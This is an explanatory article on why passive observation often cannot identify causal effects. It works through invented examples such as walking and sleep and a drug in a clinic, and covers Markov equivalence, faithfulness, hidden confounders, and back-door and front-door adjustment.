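# Non-identifiability of causal structure from passive observation

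## What it means for data to settle a causal question

Causal inference is the study of how to learn what causes what, such as whether a drug prolongs life or a training programme gets people into work. Much of the evidence comes from *passive observation*, which means recording what happens without setting the value of any variable. Even unlimited passive observation can leave a causal question open, because two accounts of the causes may predict exactly the same records but different results if someone intervened. Researchers then call the answer non-identifiable. Economists have known of the problem since at least the 1930s (Basse and Bojinov, 2020, *A general theory of identification*), and the economist Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" in 1949.

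### One table, four explanations

An invented example with two yes-or-no variables shows how this happens. Half of a population walks daily (X = 1) and half does not (X = 0). Among the walkers, 80% sleep well (Y = 1), compared with 20% of the others.

| | Sleeps well (Y = 1) | Sleeps badly (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Walks daily (X = 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Does not walk (X = 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

These four numbers are the *joint distribution* of X and Y, the probability of each combination of their values. An unlimited record of who walks and who sleeps well would give us these numbers to any precision, and nothing else. Here are four ways this distribution could have arisen.

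| Model | How the values arise | Arrows | Good sleepers if all walk | Good sleepers if nobody walks | Effect of walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X is a fair coin; Y matches X with probability 0.8 | X → Y | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| B | Y is a fair coin; X matches Y with probability 0.8 | Y → X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | Good health U is a fair coin; X = U; Y matches U with probability 0.8 | U → X, U → Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
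| D | X = U again; Y = 1 has probability 0.8 if X = 1 and U = 1, 0.2 if X = 0 and U = 0, 0 if X = 1 and U = 0, and 1 if X = 0 and U = 1 | U → X, U → Y, X → Y | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Each row is a *structural causal model*. *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines such a model by four components: background variables that the model leaves unexplained, the variables it does explain, a function for each explained variable that computes its value from its direct causes and the background, and a probability distribution over the background. In model C, the background variables are the health coin U and whatever makes sleep differ from health one time in five.

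The functions have a direction. We can rewrite y = 2x as x = y/2 without changing its content, so an ordinary equation cannot express that diseases cause symptoms and not the reverse. The geneticist Sewall Wright dealt with this in the 1920s by drawing arrows beside his equations, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009) relates in *Causal inference in statistics*. A *causal graph* keeps only the arrows, one from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. Pearl points out that the assumptions lie in the missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow from X to Y assumes that X has no direct influence on Y, while including one allows an influence of any size, to be estimated from data.

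An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the model, the intervention replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The *average effect* of X on Y is the mean of Y if everyone were given X = 1 minus the mean of Y if everyone were given X = 0.

In Model D's undisturbed population, the healthy half all walk and 80% of them sleep well, while the unhealthy half never walk and 20% of them sleep well. These figures reproduce the table. If everyone is made to walk, 80% of the healthy and none of the unhealthy sleep well, so the overall share is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. If everyone is kept at home, all of the healthy and 20% of the unhealthy sleep well, so the share is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Walking therefore lowers the share who sleep well by 20 percentage points, although walkers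 in the undisturbed population sleep well four times as often as non-walkers.

Health in models C and D is a *common cause*, or *confounder*, which is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. It is *hidden* if nobody recorded it. Recording it is the usual remedy, but that would fail here because models C and D differ only for unhealthy people who walk and healthy people who stay in, and there are no such people to observe. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review of the main formalisms, lists among the conditions for adjusting for a recorded confounder that every treatment must actually occur at every value of the confounder.

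The pattern behind Model D is less contrived than the numbers that might lead a reader to reject it. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a clinic in which physicians prescribe a drug mainly to patients with a certain symptom. Only patients with a natural resistance to the disease show the symptom, and the drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Among the treated, 74% survive, against 32% of the untreated. If every patient received the drug, 25% would survive; if none did, 40% would. The drug looks good for everybody because the physicians prescribe it mainly to the patients it helps.

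The recipe for interventions assumes autonomy, meaning that the equation for Y stays the same when someone replaces the equation for X. Wang and colleagues warn that this can fail in real systems, since giving a treatment can change how patients behave or how they report the outcome. For example, someone whom a researcher sends out to walk at six every morning may sleep differently from someone who likes to walk. Wang and colleagues also require the treatment to be well defined, but "walks daily" covers both a stroll to the shop and a ten-mile march. The four models assume that autonomy holds and that the treatment is well defined.

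### What a randomized experiment adds

Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each person and has those who get heads walk and those who get tails stay in. In the model, the coin replaces the old equation for X with a source of randomness unrelated to every other variable, so every arrow into X disappears from the graph. Health no longer affects who walks, so both groups contain the same mix of healthy and unhealthy people, and the difference in their sleep is the average effect of walking.

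If model A is true, 80% of the assigned walkers and 20% of the others will sleep well. If B or C is true, the figure is 50% in both groups. If D is true, it is 40% among the walkers and 60% among those who stayed in. The experiment therefore distinguishes A and D from each other and from B and C. It cannot distinguish B from C, because walking has no effect on sleep in either; a later section describes an experiment that can. The experiment can identify D because the coin assigns some unhealthy people to walk and some healthy people to stay in, combinations that were missing from the passive data.

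Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes the same gain in terms of missing data. Each person has two possible outcomes, one with walking and one without, and an observer can record only one of them. In passive data, the reason an outcome is missing may be related to sleep, through health or anything else. In an ideal experiment, where everyone complies and nobody drops out, the coin decides which outcome is missing, so the people the researcher saw walking stand in fairly for those she did not. Cox (2004) credits the statistician R. A. Fisher's work of 1926 and 1935 with showing that randomization supports causal conclusions, with a calculable uncertainty, without special assumptions about the material under study.

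### Identification and estimation

The word *identified* has an exact meaning, and most of the later argument depends on it. Fix a class of models, namely all those that satisfy certain assumptions, and fix a kind of data. The data identify a quantity, relative to that class, if any two models in the class that agree on the data also agree on the quantity. Pearl's version for passive data uses P(M) for the joint distribution that a model M generates and Q(M) for the quantity of interest. Q is identified if, for every pair M1 and M2 in the class,

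P(M1) = P(M2) implies Q(M1) = Q(M2).

If two models in a class have the same P but different Q, then Q is not identified in that class. Models A and C are such a pair for the effect of walking, in any class that allows hidden common causes.

If we restrict the class to models in which sleep has no influence on walking and the two share no common cause, models B, C and D drop out. In every remaining model, whatever else affects sleep is independent of who walks. The people who walk are therefore a fair sample of everyone, and the share of good sleepers among them equals the share there would be if everyone walked. The effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in every model of the class. The table is unchanged, and it now settles the effect only because we added two assumptions that cannot be checked against it. Pearl makes the general point that every causal conclusion from passive data depends on some causal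 assumption that passive data cannot test, although a large set of assumptions taken together often has testable consequences.

The answer also depends on what one wants to know. If everything except B and C had been ruled out, the table would identify the effect of walking, which is zero in both, but not the graph. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (2024), a survey, distinguishes identifying the graph, identifying the whole model and identifying one particular effect. The whole model is enough to answer any question about interventions. Calling a dataset "causal" or "merely correlational" in general is therefore careless. According to *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026), one must first specify the target, the distribution of the observed data and the assumptions one maintains.

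Basse and Bojinov distinguish identification at one particular observation from identification everywhere. Suppose we observe the square of an unknown number. Observing 0 identifies the number, but observing 4 does not, since the number could be 2 or −2. If we also assume that the number is not negative, every possible observation identifies it. Similarly, the data we happen to observe can settle some causal questions that other possible data would leave open.

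All of this assumes unlimited data. Koopmans made that assumption deliberately. In a passage that Manski quotes, he says that nobody ever knows the probability distribution of the observations exactly, but that pretending to know it lets us separate the limits of inference from the chance variation in a finite sample. That variation produces *estimation error*, which shrinks with more data. In a survey of 100 people, the standard error of the 60-point gap between walkers and non-walkers is about 8 points. It falls to about 0.8 points with 10,000 people and 0.08 with a million. The effects in models A and D still differ by 80 points, however large the sample.

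Assigning probabilities to the models makes no difference. An investigator who starts by giving each of the four models a probability of one quarter will still give each one quarter after a million observations, because any given record of X and Y is equally likely under all four. Pearl notes that the influence of ordinary statistical priors fades as the sample grows, whereas sensitivity to a causal assumption persists at any sample size.

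A prior that favours simple models would break some of the ties. Manski surveys the long tradition behind that preference, including in artificial intelligence research, and reports that he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Even if he is too strict, simplicity helps little here. It counts against model D but does not favour either A or B, since they are the same model with the variable names exchanged.

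Identification is necessary but not quite sufficient for learning a quantity from data. *What can be estimated?* (2019) criticizes treating "identified" and "estimable from data" as synonyms. It argues that estimating a quantity, even in principle, requires restricting the kinds of function a model may contain in ways that identification does not. The difference disappears with two yes-or-no variables but may remain with thousands of continuous ones.

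### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, together called the *causal hierarchy*. Bareinboim and colleagues match them to seeing, doing and imagining. For the walking population, one question from each level would be:

- What is observed: given that a person walks, how likely is she to sleep well?
- What an intervention would do: if everyone were made to walk, how many would sleep well?
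- What would have happened otherwise: Ann walked yesterday and slept badly; would she have slept well had she stayed in?

The table is enough to answer the question about what is observed, and all four models give the same answer. They do not all give the same answer to the question about an intervention. The question about Ann is *counterfactual*, meaning that it concerns what would have happened to the same case under a different action, and even a perfect experiment may not answer it.

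Suppose that model A is correct, so that in an experiment 80% of the people assigned to walk sleep well, compared with 20% of those assigned to stay in. This could happen because 80% of people sleep well if they walk and badly if they stay in, while the other 20% respond the opposite way. Ann, who walked and slept badly, would then be in the second group and would have slept well if she had stayed in. The same result could also occur if 20% of people sleep well either way, 20% sleep badly either way, and the other 60% sleep well only if they walk. In that case Ann sleeps badly either way, and staying in would not have helped her. Both versions produce the same passive table and the same experimental result, but they differ on whether Ann would have slept well at home.

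Wang and colleagues borrow an example to show the difference between the effect of an intervention and a counterfactual. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you say heads and lose. As a policy, saying heads rather than tails has no effect on your expected winnings. But given that the coin landed tails, saying heads cost you $10,000.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the levels stay distinct in almost every structural causal model, a theorem that the section on hidden common causes takes up. They also remark that this hierarchy is unrelated to the ones computer scientists use to rank problems by the time or memory they require. Someone who has information from only one level cannot answer questions at a higher level by computing for longer or collecting more of the same data. Even an investigator of unlimited intelligence could not answer those questions from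 the walking table alone.

Real investigators have far more than one table of data, and a very capable one might have nearly everything ever written down. How much could an investigator learn about causes from all existing records, without being able to act? The four models settle this question for one extreme case, with two variables and no background knowledge. In general, the answer depends on which further assumptions the investigator is justified in making and on what the records contain. Those records include the results of many experiments that other people have run.

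## Causal graphs that observation cannot tell apart

Models A and B of the walking table differ only in the direction of one arrow, and we cannot tell them apart from records of walking and sleep alone. Records of more variables sometimes make this possible. Throughout this section, we assume that the records include every common cause of the recorded variables, which researchers call *causal sufficiency*. This assumption rules out models C and D, in which nobody recorded health, so only the arrows among the recorded variables remain to be determined.

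### Chain, fork and collider

Let X, Y and Z be any three variables, with links between X and Y and between Y and Z, but not between X and Z. A causal graph splits the joint distribution into one factor for each variable, which is the probability of that variable given its *parents*, or direct causes.

- Chain, X → Y → Z: P(x) · P(y | x) · P(z | y)
- Fork, X ← Y → Z: P(y) · P(x | y) · P(z | y)
- Collider, X → Y ← Z: P(x) · P(z) · P(y | x, z)

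The chain X → Y → Z and the fork X ← Y → Z share the factor P(z | y). The chain's remaining factors, P(x) · P(y | x), and the fork's, P(y) · P(x | y), are two ways of writing P(x, y), so the two graphs can produce exactly the same joint distributions. The same rewriting shows that the reversed chain Z → Y → X can produce them too. In all three graphs, X and Z can vary together, but they are independent among cases that share the same value of Y. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) opens with this example.

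A collider has the opposite pattern. For example, a bell (Y) rings if at least one of two fair coins (X and Z) lands heads. The coins are independent, but among the tosses on which the bell rang, the first coin shows heads two times in three, and it must show heads if the second shows tails. Conditioning on the bell therefore makes the coins dependent. No chain or fork can reproduce this pattern, whatever its probabilities, because X and Z are always independent given Y in those graphs.

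Someone who plans to act needs to know which graph is right, because setting X can change Z in the chain but never in the fork. Verma and Pearl's abstract is misleading when it calls two models equivalent if no experiment could distinguish them. Their formal definition compares only probability distributions, so it counts the chain and the fork as equivalent, even though an experimenter could tell them apart by setting X and watching Z.

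### Reading independences off a graph

Larger graphs contain many chains, forks and colliders, and *d-separation* is the rule for combining them. To find out whether a graph makes two variables independent given a set S of other variables:

1. List every path between the two variables, following links in either direction.
2. On each path, mark the colliders, where two arrows of the path meet head to head.
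3. Check whether S blocks the path. It does so if it contains a variable on the path that is not a collider, or if the path has a collider such that neither it nor any of its effects, direct or indirect, is in S.
4. If S blocks every path, S d-separates the two variables.

Conditioning on an effect of a collider can also make the collider's causes dependent, because the effect carries information about the collider. For example, if two coin tosses determine whether a bell rings, and a dog barks whenever it rings, hearing the dog bark gives information about the coins.

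Suppose that working hours influence both how much people walk and how much coffee they drink, and that walking and coffee both influence sleep. Two paths connect walking and coffee. The path through hours is a fork, so the conditioning set S must contain hours to block it. Sleep is a collider on the other path and blocks it unless S contains sleep. So hours alone d-separates walking from coffee, but hours and sleep together do not. S must contain both walking and coffee to d-separate hours from sleep.

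If S d-separates two variables, they are independent given S in every distribution that the graph can generate. This follows from the factorization.

### When two graphs are equivalent

Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links and the same colliders whose parents are not linked. A graph's *Markov equivalence class* is the set of all graphs equivalent to it.

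The proof recovers these features from the list of d-separations. Nothing can block a direct link, so no set separates two linked variables. If two variables are not linked, Verma and Pearl show that the parents of both, taken as one set, always separate them. The separations therefore determine the links. When a and b are each linked to c but not to each other, the separations also determine whether c is a collider between them. If it is, no set containing c separates a and b, because including c opens the path a–c–b. If it is not, every set that separates them must contain c. For the converse, Verma and Pearl argue by induction that every unblocked path in one graph has a counterpart in the other. The theorem leaves out colliders whose parents are linked because no set separates those parents, whether or not the variable between them is a collider.

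### Recovering the class from data

The same reasoning gives a procedure for finding the class if we also assume *faithfulness*, which says that every independence in the data comes from the graph and none from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose the graph of hours, walking, coffee and sleep is the true one, and an investigator who does not know this has unlimited records of the four variables.

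1. *Find the links.* For each pair she looks for a set of other variables that makes the pair independent. Walking and coffee are independent given hours, and hours and sleep are independent given walking and coffee. No set works for the other four pairs, so she draws the links hours–walking, hours–coffee, walking–sleep and coffee–sleep.
2. *Find the colliders.* Walking and coffee have no link but share two neighbours, hours and sleep. Hours is in the set that separated them, so it is not a collider. Adding sleep to that set makes walking and coffee dependent, so sleep is a collider, and she draws walking → sleep ← coffee. The set that separated hours from sleep contains both of their shared neighbours, so neither of those is a collider.
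3. *Complete the graph.* She directs any remaining link for which one of the two directions would create a loop or a new collider with unlinked parents. Neither hours–walking nor hours–coffee meets this condition.

She ends with a partly directed graph that has two arrows into sleep and two undirected links. Three graphs fit it: walking ← hours → coffee, walking → hours → coffee, and walking ← hours ← coffee, each with the same two arrows into sleep. The fourth combination, walking → hours ← coffee, would add a collider that the data exclude.

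Walking is a direct cause of sleep in all three graphs, so the passive data establish an arrow that the two-variable table left open. They do not determine the average effect of walking. If hours influence walking, the investigator must compare walkers with non-walkers who work the same hours. If walking influences hours, the effect is the simple difference between walkers and non-walkers, because part of the effect runs through hours and coffee. She cannot tell from these records which of the two estimates is correct.

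In other graphs, observation determines the direction of every arrow. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, use the graph X1 → X3 ← X2 with a further arrow X3 → X4. The collider at X3 fixes the first two arrows. The link X3–X4 must point towards X4 because the opposite direction would create new colliders at X3. The graph is therefore the only member of its equivalence class.

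The procedure can also show that its assumptions are false. Suppose that walking and coffee had been independent given hours and sleep together, but not given hours alone. Then none of the four variables would be a collider. But giving directions to all four links in a ring always produces a collider or a loop, so no causal graph on these variables would fit. Verma and Pearl, in *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies*, later gave a general method for checking whether any graph fits a given list of independences.

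With four variables there are at most 24 independences to test. The widely used PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes links by testing for independence, holding small sets of other variables fixed first. Zhang, Shiragur and Uhler (2024), in *Membership Testing in Markov Equivalence Classes via Independence Query Oracles*, estimate that it needs roughly n²(n−1)^(d−1)/(d−1)! tests, where n is the number of variables and d is the largest number of parents of any variable. For 100 variables with at most three parents each, that is about 49 million tests. Verma and Pearl warn that the sample needed for a reliable test grows exponentially with the number of variables held fixed.

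### How large the classes are

With three variables there are 25 possible graphs. One has no links and forms a class by itself. Six have a single link and form three classes of two. Twelve have two links, and each of the three ways of placing two links gives one class containing only a collider and one class of three graphs. The remaining six have all three links and no independences, so they form a single class. That makes 11 classes. Gillispie and Perlman (2001), in *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, counted the classes by computer for up to ten variables.

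| Variables | Graphs | Classes | Graphs per class | Largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 25 | 11 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 4 | 543 | 185 | 2.9 | 24 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 | 3,628,800 |

The largest class consists of the graphs in which every pair of variables is linked. Each ordering of the n variables gives one such graph, with earlier variables causing later ones, so the class has n! members. Most classes are far smaller. At ten variables, about 27% of classes have a single member, so passive data determine every arrow if faithfulness holds. *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Schmid and Sly, 2022) proves that the expected size of a uniformly random graph's class stays below a fixed constant, however many variables there are.

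These averages are reassuring only if real causal systems resemble uniformly random graphs. Almost all graphs are dense, with a link between about half of all pairs, whereas researchers usually expect each variable to have only a few direct causes. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) proved that if each possible arrow appears with a small probability p, the expected class size is at least 2 raised to a power that grows like (1/p)/log²(1/p). If the average number of links per variable stays fixed as variables are added, this power grows almost in proportion to the number of variables.

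Reversing an arrow from v to w gives a graph in the same equivalence class exactly when v and w have the same parents apart from v itself. The reversal changes only the parents of v and w. So if a graph has k reversible links and no two of them share a variable, each can be reversed independently, and the class has at least 2ᵏ members. Thirty such links give more than a billion graphs. Sparse graphs have many variables with no parents, and if such a variable is the only parent of another, the link between them is reversible. In a dense graph, two variables rarely have matching sets of parents.

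Jahn and colleagues also drop the assumptions that the graph has no loops and no hidden common causes. For uniformly random graphs with hidden common causes, the expected class size is at least 2 to a power proportional to n², because it is often impossible to tell from the data even whether a direct link exists. For graphs with loops, the power is proportional to n, because reversing any separate loop and shifting the arrows that enter it by one place gives another graph in the same class.

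The bound for sparse graphs holds only for large n, and the constant in the proof is tiny. With natural logarithms, the bound guarantees a single reversible link only once 1/p reaches about 400,000, which requires more than two million variables. At more realistic sizes, He, Jia and Yu (2013) sampled sparse classes with up to a thousand variables in *Reversible MCMC on Markov Equivalence Classes of Sparse Directed Acyclic Graphs*. In most of these classes, the data determined the direction of most links. The undirected links formed small separate pieces, and the number of pieces grew about linearly with the number of variables. The directions in one piece do not constrain those in another, so class size still grows exponentially even though most individual directions can be determined.

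### When effects cancel

All of this recovery depends on faithfulness, and it is easy to write down a model that violates it. Let X, and the noise in each equation, be independent normal variables with variance 1, and let

Y = 0.5X + noise
Z = 0.4Y − 0.2X + noise.

X raises Z by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through Y and lowers it by 0.2 directly. These effects cancel, so X and Z are independent even though X influences Z. The investigator finds that they are independent and removes the link between them, then finds that they become dependent when she conditions on Y. She concludes that the graph is X → Y ← Z, which omits the arrow from X to Z and reverses the one from Y to Z. Raising Y by one unit raises Z by 0.4 in the true model but has no effect on Z in the recovered graph. More data will not help her, because the model Y = 0.5X + 0.345Z + noise, with suitable variances, produces the same joint distribution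 as the true model.

The usual defence is that such coincidences have probability zero. If the direct effect were −0.19 or −0.21, X and Z would be dependent. For a given graph, the coefficients that cancel exactly form a set of zero volume, so any smooth probability distribution over the coefficients gives that set probability zero. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) extends the defence beyond particular families of equations by showing that unfaithful distributions are "nowhere dense" among those that a graph allows, meaning that they never fill a region.

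The defence assumes that nothing tunes the coefficients, but a thermostat does. It makes the furnace burn more fuel in cold weather, and if it works well, the indoor temperature is almost unrelated to the weather. Living bodies regulate their temperature and blood sugar in a similar way, so cancellation may be common in the systems where people most want to know the causes.

### Near-cancellation and finite samples

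Even without tuning, a finite sample cannot distinguish exact cancellation from near-cancellation. If the direct effect in the example is −0.19, the correlation between X and Z is about 0.009, and an investigator needs roughly 90,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. If the effect is −0.199, she needs about 9 million. For any sample size, some faithful model is so close to cancellation that she will probably infer the wrong graph.

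A method is *pointwise consistent* if, for each possible true model, its chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is *uniformly consistent* if one sample size can keep the chance of error low for all the possible models at once, at least for effects above a chosen size. Under faithfulness, the recovery procedure is pointwise consistent. In 2003 the epidemiologist James Robins and three co-authors proved that no method can be uniformly consistent under the same assumptions. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) notes that this holds even without hidden common causes. The proof shows that for any model with one value of the effect, there is another model with a clearly different value whose distribution is arbitrarily close to that of the first. A test that accepts the right answer for one will usually accept the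 wrong answer for the other.

Zhang and Spirtes replied by strengthening the assumption. *λ-strong-faithfulness* requires the partial correlation between two variables to exceed some positive constant λ in absolute value whenever the graph does not d-separate them given the variables held fixed. For linear models with normal noise, the usual methods are then uniformly consistent, however small λ is, and they show that this remains true with hidden common causes.

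How much does the stronger assumption exclude? Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, drew every coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1 and derived lower bounds on the share of models that violate it. Their formulas give these minimum shares for graphs on ten variables:

| Graph | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, with all arrows pointing away from one root | 9% | 61% |
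| Single ring of links, without a loop of arrows | 37% | 99% |
| One cause acting on one outcome through eight intermediates | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The shares rise with the number of paths because each extra path between two variables gives the effects more ways to cancel. These bounds apply to linear models, but *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) cites a study of neural, nonlinear methods that confirmed them. Nobody knows whether real coefficients are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A model also counts as a violation if a single correlation is too small, even if the procedure would get most of the graph right.

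Zhang and Spirtes correctly point out that, for any graph and any smooth distribution over its coefficients, choosing a small enough λ makes violations as rare as one likes. But a smaller λ requires a larger sample. In the graph with eight intermediates, Uhler and colleagues' bound falls to 5% only when λ is about 0.00005, and detecting a correlation that small takes about three billion cases.

Another reply is to assume less and let the method abstain. Zhang and Spirtes' *k-Constraint* requires only that the correlation between two linked variables be at least a fixed fraction k of the direct effect, so a small correlation indicates a small effect. This allows weak arrows, and a uniformly consistent method must then sometimes return "no conclusion". They suggest that social scientists who drop variables with insignificant coefficients implicitly assume something similar. The k-Triangle-Faithfulness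 assumption applies a similar requirement only where three variables are all linked to one another, as X, Y and Z are in the cancelling example.

Uhler and colleagues note that the difficulty disappears if the order of the variables is known in advance. An investigator who knows that X comes before Y and Y before Z can regress Z on X and Y and get the coefficients 0.4 and −0.2 without assuming faithfulness.

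## Hidden common causes

The methods described so far for recovering a graph require data on every common cause, and investigators can rarely be sure they have it. If common causes may be hidden, almost every system has the same problem as the walking table.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues consider structural causal models without loops over a fixed, finite set of recorded variables. Hidden variables may influence anything, and the equations may have any form. The interventional level *collapses* to the observational one, relative to the true model, if every model with the same joint distribution also agrees with the true model about every intervention. Similarly, the counterfactual level collapses to the interventional one if every model that agrees with the true model about all interventions also agrees with it about all counterfactuals. Their *causal hierarchy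 theorem* is that for almost all of these models, neither collapse occurs.

A model's causal content is a finite list of probabilities, one for each counterfactual statement about its variables, and this list is a point in a space of many dimensions. "Almost all" means that the points where a collapse occurs have zero total volume, as do the exactly cancelling coefficients that violate faithfulness.

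Every causal model, without exception, has a rival with the same joint distribution but different effects of interventions. If interventions have effects in the true model, the rival can have a single hidden variable that fixes all the recorded variables at once, with the right frequencies, so that setting one never changes another. If they have none, the rival must include an effect that does not show up in the records. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which treatment and recovery look like two independent coin tosses. In the rival, each patient has two hidden coins. Patients receive treatment if their coins match, and they recover if the first coin shows heads. They would also recover if treated when the first coin shows tails and the second heads, but such patients never receive treatment because their coins do not match. The records are the same in both models, but in the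 rival, treating everyone would raise recovery from one half to three quarters.

A small change to a causal model can alter its counterfactuals without altering the results of any experiment. The simplest case comes from *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021). Suppose a drug does nothing, so that half of all patients recover with or without it and the other half never recover. Now move 1% of all patients out of each half, and let one group recover only with the drug and the other only without it. Half the patients still recover in any experiment, but the drug now rescues some people and harms others. Such a change is possible wherever outcomes have some randomness, but not in fully deterministic models, where every experiment has one certain result.

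A set can have zero volume under one way of measuring volume and not under another, so Ibeling and Icard also prove a version that does not depend on this choice. They show that the cases in which experiments settle every counterfactual form a *meager* set, which is a countable union of sets that each leave gaps inside every region, however small. The result also holds for infinitely many variables and when the investigator knows their order in time.

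Their version also limits what data can confirm. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some sequence of tests keeps the chance of wrongly accepting it below a fixed bound and, when it is true, accepts it with probability approaching one as the data grow. No assumption strong enough to answer arbitrary counterfactual questions from experimental results is verifiable in this sense, even with samples from every conceivable experiment. For example, a single exception would refute determinism, but a million identical results cannot rule out an exception that happens once in a billion cases.

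### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem allows the lower level to settle many particular questions, because a single undecided question is enough to prevent a collapse. Bareinboim and colleagues' illustration of the gap between experiments and counterfactuals includes a question that the lower level settles. In their invented population, three quarters of patients choose an AI system over a human doctor. Of these patients, 90% survive, compared with 80% of those who choose the doctor. Survival would be 89% if everyone had the AI system and 94% if everyone had the doctor.

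The passive records and the experiment together show that the patients who chose the AI system would have done better with the doctor, which neither source shows alone. The survival rate if everyone saw the doctor, 0.9375 before rounding, must equal 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × s, where s is the counterfactual survival rate of the AI system's patients under the doctor. So s is 0.983, well above the 0.90 they actually had.

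The theorem also concerns models with no assumptions placed on them. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out". Assumptions can put causes in, and a causal graph is a convenient way to write them down.

### Adjusting for what was recorded

If a causal graph has no hidden common causes, the graph and the joint distribution together determine every effect. To find the effect of setting a variable, an investigator factorizes the joint distribution according to the graph and deletes that variable's factor. For the chain X → Y → Z, setting X leaves P(y | x) · P(z | y). When some common causes are hidden, the graph and the joint distribution determine some effects but not others. A two-headed arrow in the graph marks a hidden common cause.

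Suppose that in the clinic where physicians prescribe a drug mainly to patients with a certain symptom, nobody recorded which patients are resistant to the disease. The drug and survival are connected both by the drug's effect and by the path drug ← symptom ← resistance → survival.

The *back-door criterion* determines which recorded variables remove such a connection. A set Z qualifies if it contains no effect of X and blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. In that case

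P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z).

The symptom qualifies, because it precedes the drug and lies on the only such path without being a collider. The formula follows in three steps:

1. Split the patients by symptom: P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x)).
2. Giving the drug cannot change a symptom that came before it, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z).
3. Among patients with the same symptom status, the remaining variation in who gets the drug has nothing to do with survival, so P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z).

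Bareinboim and colleagues calculate the effect directly from the model's equations, but the records alone yield the same answer:

| | Share of all patients | Share of the treated | Share of the untreated | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 23.75% | 73.7% | 3.3% | 100% | 70% |
| No symptom | 76.25% | 26.3% | 96.7% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

Weighting the survival rates by the symptom shares among the treated and the untreated gives the raw survival figures of 74% and 32%. Weighting both columns by the symptom shares among all patients gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 = 0.25 with the drug and 0.2375 × 0.70 + 0.7625 × 0.307 = 0.40 without it. Resistance does not need to be observed, because it influences prescriptions only through the symptom.

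If the clinic had not recorded the symptom, only the raw figures would remain. They fit both the true model and one in which physicians prescribe at random and the drug raises survival from 32% to 74%. Knowing that the graph has an arrow from the drug to survival and a hidden common cause of both is not enough to determine the drug's effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with that graph and the same joint distribution, but treating everyone leads to a recovery rate of one eighth in one model and five eighths in the other.

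### Working through an intermediate variable

Sometimes a graph identifies an effect even though no recorded variable blocks the path through a hidden common cause. Suppose that unrecorded health influences both walking and sleep, that walking improves sleep only by exposing people to daylight, which is recorded, and that health influences daylight exposure only through walking. The graph is walking → daylight → sleep, with a two-headed arrow between walking and sleep.

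These invented figures agree with the original walking table. Daylight reaches 75% of walkers and 25% of non-walkers. Among walkers, 85% sleep well with daylight and 65% without it. Among non-walkers, 35% sleep well with daylight and 15% without it.

- *From walking to daylight.* No common cause connects these two, so walking raises the chance of daylight from 25% to 75%.
- *From daylight to sleep.* Health connects these only through walking, so the investigator adjusts for walking. With daylight for everyone, (0.85 + 0.35)/2 = 60% would sleep well. With daylight for nobody, (0.65 + 0.15)/2 = 40% would.
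- *Both together.* If everyone walked, 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 55% would sleep well. If nobody did, 45% would.

The effect of walking is therefore 10 percentage points, while the raw gap is 60. This is *front-door adjustment*, and its general formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | z, x′) · P(x′).

The calculation depends heavily on which arrows are missing from the causal diagram. If walking also improved sleep by tiring people out, the calculation would leave out that part of the effect, and the records of these three variables would not reveal the mistake.

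### Exactly which effects a graph identifies

Pearl's *do-calculus*, published in 1995, reduces such derivations to three rules. They let an investigator drop an observation from an expression, replace an intervention with an observation, or drop an intervention. Each rule applies when d-separation holds in a version of the graph with certain arrows removed. In step 3 of the clinic derivation, for example, she removes the drug's outgoing arrow and checks that the symptom then separates the drug from survival.

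Several groups later proved that these rules are complete. An effect is identified from a graph and a given collection of observational and experimental distributions if and only if some sequence of the rules rewrites it in terms of those distributions. If no sequence does, there are two models with the same graph and distributions that give different values for the effect, so the investigator needs other kinds of data or further assumptions.

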